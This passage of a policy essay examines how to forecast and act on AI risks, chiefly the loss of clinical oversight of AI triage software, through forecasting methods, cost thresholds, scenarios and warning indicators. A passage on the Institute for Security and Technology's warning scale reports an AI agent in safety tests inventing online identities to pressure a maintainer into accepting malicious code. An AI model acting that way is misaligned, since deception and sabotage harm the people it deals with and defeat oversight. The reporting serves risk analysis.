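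This gives people a reason to work hard on a question about 2100, because they don't have to wait until then for their reward. It can also show whether a result is reproducible. If two teams that have not communicated give 4% and 5% for the loss of triage oversight, the figure probably doesn't depend on who joined which team. If they give 2% and 40%, a ministry should not rely on either estimate.

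Agreement between the teams does not show that they are right, especially if their members have read the same reports and learned the same habits. For example, anyone who predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% probability of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would have earned a perfect reciprocal score, even though the superforecasters were badly wrong.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using private information. Suppose one forecaster has learned that a large hospital group is about to remove nurses from triage. If she expects the other team not to know this, she earns more by predicting their uninformed answer than by giving her own. The method can therefore check effort and consistency, but not accuracy.

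### Early answers to long questions

Forecasters could also choose a question that someone can settle soon and whose answer should change the long-run estimate. For triage, they might ask whether nurses in a national test at the end of 2028 will miss more than half of the planted errors. Suppose a forecaster gives that a 30% chance, and thinks that if it happens, the chance of losing oversight by the end of 2035 is 45%. If her overall estimate is 20%, her estimate for the case in which nurses pass follows from

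0.20 = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × *x*,

which gives *x* ≈ 9%. She has therefore committed herself in advance to raising her forecast to 45% or lowering it to 9%. If she keeps it at 20% whatever the result, either she did not mean her earlier answers or she has learned something else in the meantime.

After many such questions, an analyst can check whether events she gave a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The 45% forecast will remain untested until the end of 2035. This gap is serious because forecasters can disagree about what an event implies, as the sceptics and concerned experts did in their eight-week debate about AI risk.

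The answer to an early question can also turn out to be yes for the wrong reason. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on a broad knowledge test rose from about 43% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 within three years. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions during training. Hospitals could similarly train nurses to recognise the regulator's planted errors without improving their review of real patients. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep changing the errors while making sure they stayed equally hard to detect.

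Researchers could test part of the 45% estimate by asking a similar question about individual hospitals. Suppose 40 hospitals fail the test in 2028, and the forecaster gives each a 45% chance of losing effective review by the end of 2035. At a constant yearly risk, about six of them (16%) should have lost it by the end of 2030. If none had, she would need to lower her estimate or explain why the risk comes later. She might reply that managers will not remove the remaining nurses until their contracts end in 2032. The regulator could check that prediction too.

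## Reporting and acting on uncalibrated estimates

A health ministry has to decide how many triage nurses to train long before anyone can check a forecast for 2035, so it must either use estimates that nobody can yet calibrate or ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Extinction is far more extreme than a loss of human oversight in hospitals, so only part of their argument applies to triage.

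### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited. Citing an expert's estimate of 10% does not explain the ban unless the expert can justify that number.

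Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident rates of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the result by 20%. No group of past events resembles extinction by AI nearly as closely. Astronomers estimating the risk from asteroids can also use physics. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

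That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions would not settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and around a trillion with a Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

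That conclusion is too strong, because the auditor could limit the check to events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If 300 such events are independent and none of them happens, 1% was probably too high, since a true rate of 1% would produce at least one event about 95% of the time. But no one has close to 300 such events for AI catastrophes.

Officials may also misread the numbers they receive. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

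Their objection is narrower than their title suggests. They do not object to companies using such forecasts, and they accept that forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects can guide policy. They also want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible.

### What carries over to triage

Forecasts about triage have better comparison groups than forecasts about extinction. A country has many hospitals, and their past software purchases are some evidence of whether they will buy more. Tests with planted errors could show how often staff catch mistakes. But no country is known to have lost effective review of triage for a whole year, so past frequencies are little help in estimating how likely that last step is. No theory fills that gap either, and panel members would probably give widely different estimates.

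The political principle applies much less when a regulator plants errors in triage software, because this restricts nobody's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that forecasts need less justification when the policy has lower stakes. But a ban on automated triage might make patients wait longer, so the ministry would owe them better reasons than a panel's guess.

The most common reply to their argument is that people who refuse to give a number still rely on an implicit one. A ministry that rejects a safeguard because the risk seems too small has judged the probability, even if it never wrote it down. Words such as "unlikely" also express a probability, but people interpret them differently. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer reported an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned very different percentages to the same phrases. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a probability judgement in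 words when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk.

They answer that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict freedom. That rule is sensible for bans, but it doesn't help a ministry decide how to spend its own budget, because patients could suffer if it wrongly does nothing. The reply about implicit numbers shows that the ministry has to judge the risk somehow, but not that a panel's 5% is any better than the ministry's own hunch.

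A reader commented on the essay that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a forecast that already assumes future safeguards can't show whether those safeguards are worth adopting.

### When 5% and 20% lead to the same decision

Suppose a national programme would keep trained triage nurses and a manual fallback in every hospital. It costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a loss of oversight that would cost the country $100 billion. If *p* is the probability of that loss without the programme, the programme is worth buying when

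*p* × ½ × $100 billion > $1 billion,

which means when *p* is above 2%. At 5%, the programme prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion, and at 20% it prevents $10 billion, so both estimates recommend buying it. At 1% it prevents only $0.5 billion and is not worth the money.

If this programme is the only thing the ministry has to decide, it therefore doesn't need to settle whether the expert who says 5% or the one who says 20% is right. It also doesn't need to choose between the panel estimates of 5%, 12% and 22%, which the organisers got by combining the same five answers in different ways. But if four panellists had answered zero and the fifth 11%, the mean would be 2.2% and the median zero, so the decision would depend on one person's answer and on the choice of average.

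More research is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the ministry thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. If it buys the programme now, it gains $500 million on average. If it first learned which figure was right, it would buy only at 5% and gain $750 million on average, so the research is worth up to $250 million. If the two possibilities were 5% and 20%, the research would be worth nothing for this decision, because the ministry would buy the programme either way.

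The difference between the experts' estimates could still matter for the next decision. Suppose a second programme costs $4 billion and halves the risk that remains after the first. It is worth funding only if the original probability is above 16%, so the experts who said 5% and 20% would now disagree about whether to fund it.

The effect of the safeguard matters as much as the probability. If the first programme reduced the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the threshold would rise from 2% to 10%. The ministry might learn more by trialling the programme in a few hospitals than by asking another panel to forecast 2035.

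A permanent loss of oversight lowers the threshold for acting. Suppose the loss costs $10 billion a year. If the country can restore clinical review after three years, the total is $30 billion and the threshold is about 6.7%. If the loss is permanent, and the ministry discounts future costs at 3% a year, the total is about $333 billion and the threshold falls to 0.6%. Waiting also becomes more dangerous. A ministry can usually delay if it can repair the damage later, but not if the last people who know how to do triage without software are about to retire.

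This means that the most serious losses have the lowest thresholds, where probability estimates are least reliable. For a loss of $10 trillion, the programme would be worth buying if the probability of the loss were 0.02%, but the difference between 0.01% and 0.03% is too small for any survey to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any chance that God exists decisive. The calculation is useful for a large but limited loss, but if the loss is so large that any probability above zero justifies any expense, the probability no longer affects the decision.

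### "Intolerable" at 10%, compelling at 5%

According to the MIT Delphi study of 24 risks, most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action.

If the 10% were a measured frequency, this would be an understatement. A 10% chance over the survey's period equals about 2.1% a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. That limit is about 100 times lower than 2.1%, and it is for accidents with far fewer deaths. However, it applies to a single industrial activity, while the survey asked about AI everywhere.

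The panel also counted financial losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Three Atlantic hurricanes since 2005 (Katrina, Harvey and Ian) each caused more damage than that. Governments respond to hurricanes with sea walls, building codes and insurance, so they can tolerate a substantial chance of a $100 billion loss. "Intolerable" fits a million deaths much better, but the 10% figure doesn't show how much of the probability comes from deaths.

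The 10% is also a belief reported in a survey. Industrial risk estimates aren't always measured directly either, but critics could recalculate the 1975 reactor study's estimate from the records of failed parts. They can check a survey's estimate only by asking other people, who may give a different number. If 10% automatically triggered regulation, the choice of panellists, or of the mean over the median, could decide whether an industry faced new rules.

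Regulators can borrow these industries' practice of making companies supply the evidence. A drug company has to test its product before selling it, and regulators do not rely on a survey of doctors to estimate the chance that an untested drug is deadly. A health ministry could likewise require hospitals to show that staff catch most planted errors before the software sorts real patients. A hospital that couldn't show this would fail, regardless of any forecast for 2035. The MIT team makes the related point that aviation, medicines and nuclear power have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

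The Institute for Security and Technology uses a lower figure, arguing that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a security priority. The institute does not say that the probability is 5%, and in its summary of the same report it acknowledges that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist.

The claim is plausible because the worst case is so bad that a much lower probability would also justify concern, but this makes the 5% threshold arbitrary. The claim also doesn't specify a period. A 5% chance by the end of 2030 means about 1.3% a year from the end of 2026, while a 5% chance by the end of the century means about 0.07% a year. Nor does the claim specify how much to spend on a "priority", so an official could accept it and spend either $1 million or $100 billion.

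### Planning without a single probability

Officials can also plan for several futures without deciding how likely each one is. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, built from six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries. Estimating their likelihood was outside its scope. For the first edition, the office combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative.

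In two of the new scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most people at most mental tasks by 2030. People stay involved in most tasks in the first scenario but are pushed out of most of them in the second. The same level of capability can therefore lead to opposite results for oversight, depending on what institutions do.

A ministry could test its nurse programme against each scenario. In Augmented Growth, hospitals might keep the nurses anyway, so the programme would add little. In Transformation Economy, hospitals would be under pressure to remove the nurses, and the programme would need legal protection as well as money. In Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at almost everything and misaligned systems pose severe risks, a nurse might be unable to judge the software, and the money might do more good paying for a way to run the hospital without the software.

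This exercise can expose weak points in a plan, but it can't show how much to spend on each. If the ministry divides its budget equally among five futures, it makes another implicit judgement, that they are equally important. The Government Office for Science also makes such judgements in words, for example that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030. It says that collecting more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That may be true of relations between China and the United States, but data could show whether nurses catch errors.

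The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* deals with uncertainty by looking only 36 months ahead. The German institute argues that beyond that, investment, talent and institutions affect one another in ways that are too hard to untangle. The near future is easier to forecast partly because data centres take two to four years to build, so companies have already made most of the decisions about hardware. The institute still gives probabilities for this period: 5% for a plateau in AI capability, 50% for progress at the recent pace and 45% for acceleration. These come from what it calls structured judgement, and nobody has calibrated them either.

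The institute's recommendations depend less on its probabilities because 19 of its measures are meant to make sense in all three cases. The institute also lists events that would make it reconsider the probabilities, including a METR task horizon above 24 hours. METR's reported November results would meet that condition. The institute's rule is to review the evidence within two weeks of such an event and publish an update if a probability changes by more than five percentage points.

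A three-year horizon is reasonable for buying software, which a hospital can replace, but too short for deciding whether to train nurses, who may work for 40 years.

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. The researchers also explain that officials have made little use of forecasts because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how a forecast changes under different investments. If a panel put the risk for triage at 10% with the nurse programme and 20% without it, the ministry would have an estimate of both the risk and the programme's effect.

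They take seriously the harm that preparing too early could do. This harm would be harder to see than the damage if powerful AI arrived soon and governments were unprepared, because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. They therefore favour measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government.

They also recommend agreeing in advance on what evidence would make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that does more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. Policy barely changed when AI passed professional exams and beat tests meant to stay difficult for years, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant.

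However, leaving everything to discretion is risky when oversight is lost gradually, because each small decline is easy to excuse. A ministry could commit to holding a review whenever a test result falls below a set level and publishing the reasons for its decision, even if it decides to do nothing.

### Three warning signs in triage

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to watch for threats such as an invasion. Analysts list the signs they would expect to see, called indicators, and look for documented evidence that one has appeared, called an indication. The Institute for Security and Technology based its warning scale for loss of control on this method. Ritika Verma, one of the scale's creators, says in an institute interview that the scale should help policymakers see when to pause, take stock and intervene proportionately.

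The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applies the scale to that summer's incidents. On 6 August the institute rated three sets of them at level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside research and several findings that point to the same indicator. The first two were the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models. The third came from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the testers found no evidence of harm.

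The method still requires a lot of judgement, as this rating shows. The institute matched the third case to three indicators, and it lists three indicators in a single case as one of the signs of level 4. It may have chosen the lower rating because the other signs of level 4 include widespread incidents and measurable harm, but another analyst could defend level 4 with the same facts.

Measurable indicators leave less room for this kind of dispute. For triage, a regulator could use three. The limits here are only illustrations.

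| Indicator | How to measure it | Review the plan if | Restore clinical review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that staff correct in time | Plant 100 wrong categories in each hospital every six months | Below 70% | Below 50% twice in a row |
| Decisions with enough time for a proper check | Compare the software's time records with the time a check takes | Below 75% | Below 50% for three months |
| Time to resume triage without the software | Switch it off without warning, with extra staff standing by | Over one hour | Over four hours |

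Together, the results would show what has gone wrong. If staff have enough time and manage well without the software but miss planted errors, they have probably stopped checking, and the hospital could change how the software presents its advice. If they have too little time, the hospital needs more nurses. If they can no longer work without the software, they are losing the skill, which is the slowest of these problems to fix. This result is the best sign that a loss of oversight could become hard to reverse.

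A test with 100 errors will cause some false alarms. A hospital whose staff catch 80% of errors on average has about a 0.6% chance of scoring below 70% by chance alone. In a country with 200 such hospitals, each round of tests would produce roughly one false alarm. A review costs little, so this rate is acceptable, but the regulator should repeat the test before ordering a hospital to reorganise its emergency department.

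The regulator can use this table without a probability for 2035. Someone still has to choose the limits, and the right choice depends on the harm from missed errors and the cost of extra nurses. Both are easier to estimate than the chance of an unprecedented event, and the regulator can adjust the limits after every round.

### What an estimate has to state

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said technology leaders in Silicon Valley believe that "the entire world will change" within two to four years. The appliedAI Institute quotes this as an expectation already driving investment. The claim has a deadline of July 2029 at the latest but includes no event that anyone could check.

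A usable estimate states the event, the period, the probability with a range, the method, the conditions it assumes and the evidence that would change it. Someone who takes the Silicon Valley prediction to mean that people will lose oversight of triage could rewrite it like this, with invented numbers:

> One forecaster gives a 3% probability, with a range of 0.5% to 10%, that for twelve months in a row ending by 31 July 2029, the public hospitals of a named country will act on more than half of their emergency triage decisions with no clinician able to review and overturn them in time. She multiplied three conditional probabilities: 15% that AI takes over most triage by July 2028, 40% that staff then lose effective review, and 50% that nobody restores it for a year. The range comes from setting all three to the lowest or highest values she finds reasonable. Nobody has tested her calibration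 on questions like this. Her estimate assumes that the law continues to allow automated triage and that the government does not fund the nurse programme. With the programme, the probability is 1.5%. If staff miss more than half of the planted errors in a national test in 2027, which has a 20% chance, the estimate rises to 11%. Otherwise it falls to 1%.

This version is much less exciting than the original and covers only one task in one sector, but a reader can dispute each part separately and the ministry can use it. The range spans the 2% threshold at which the $1 billion programme becomes worthwhile, so the ministry can't be sure it should buy. On average, buying now would gain the ministry $500 million, while waiting for the test and buying only if staff fail would gain $900 million, provided the delay doesn't make the programme less effective. The ministry should run the test first if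 it costs less than the $400 million difference.
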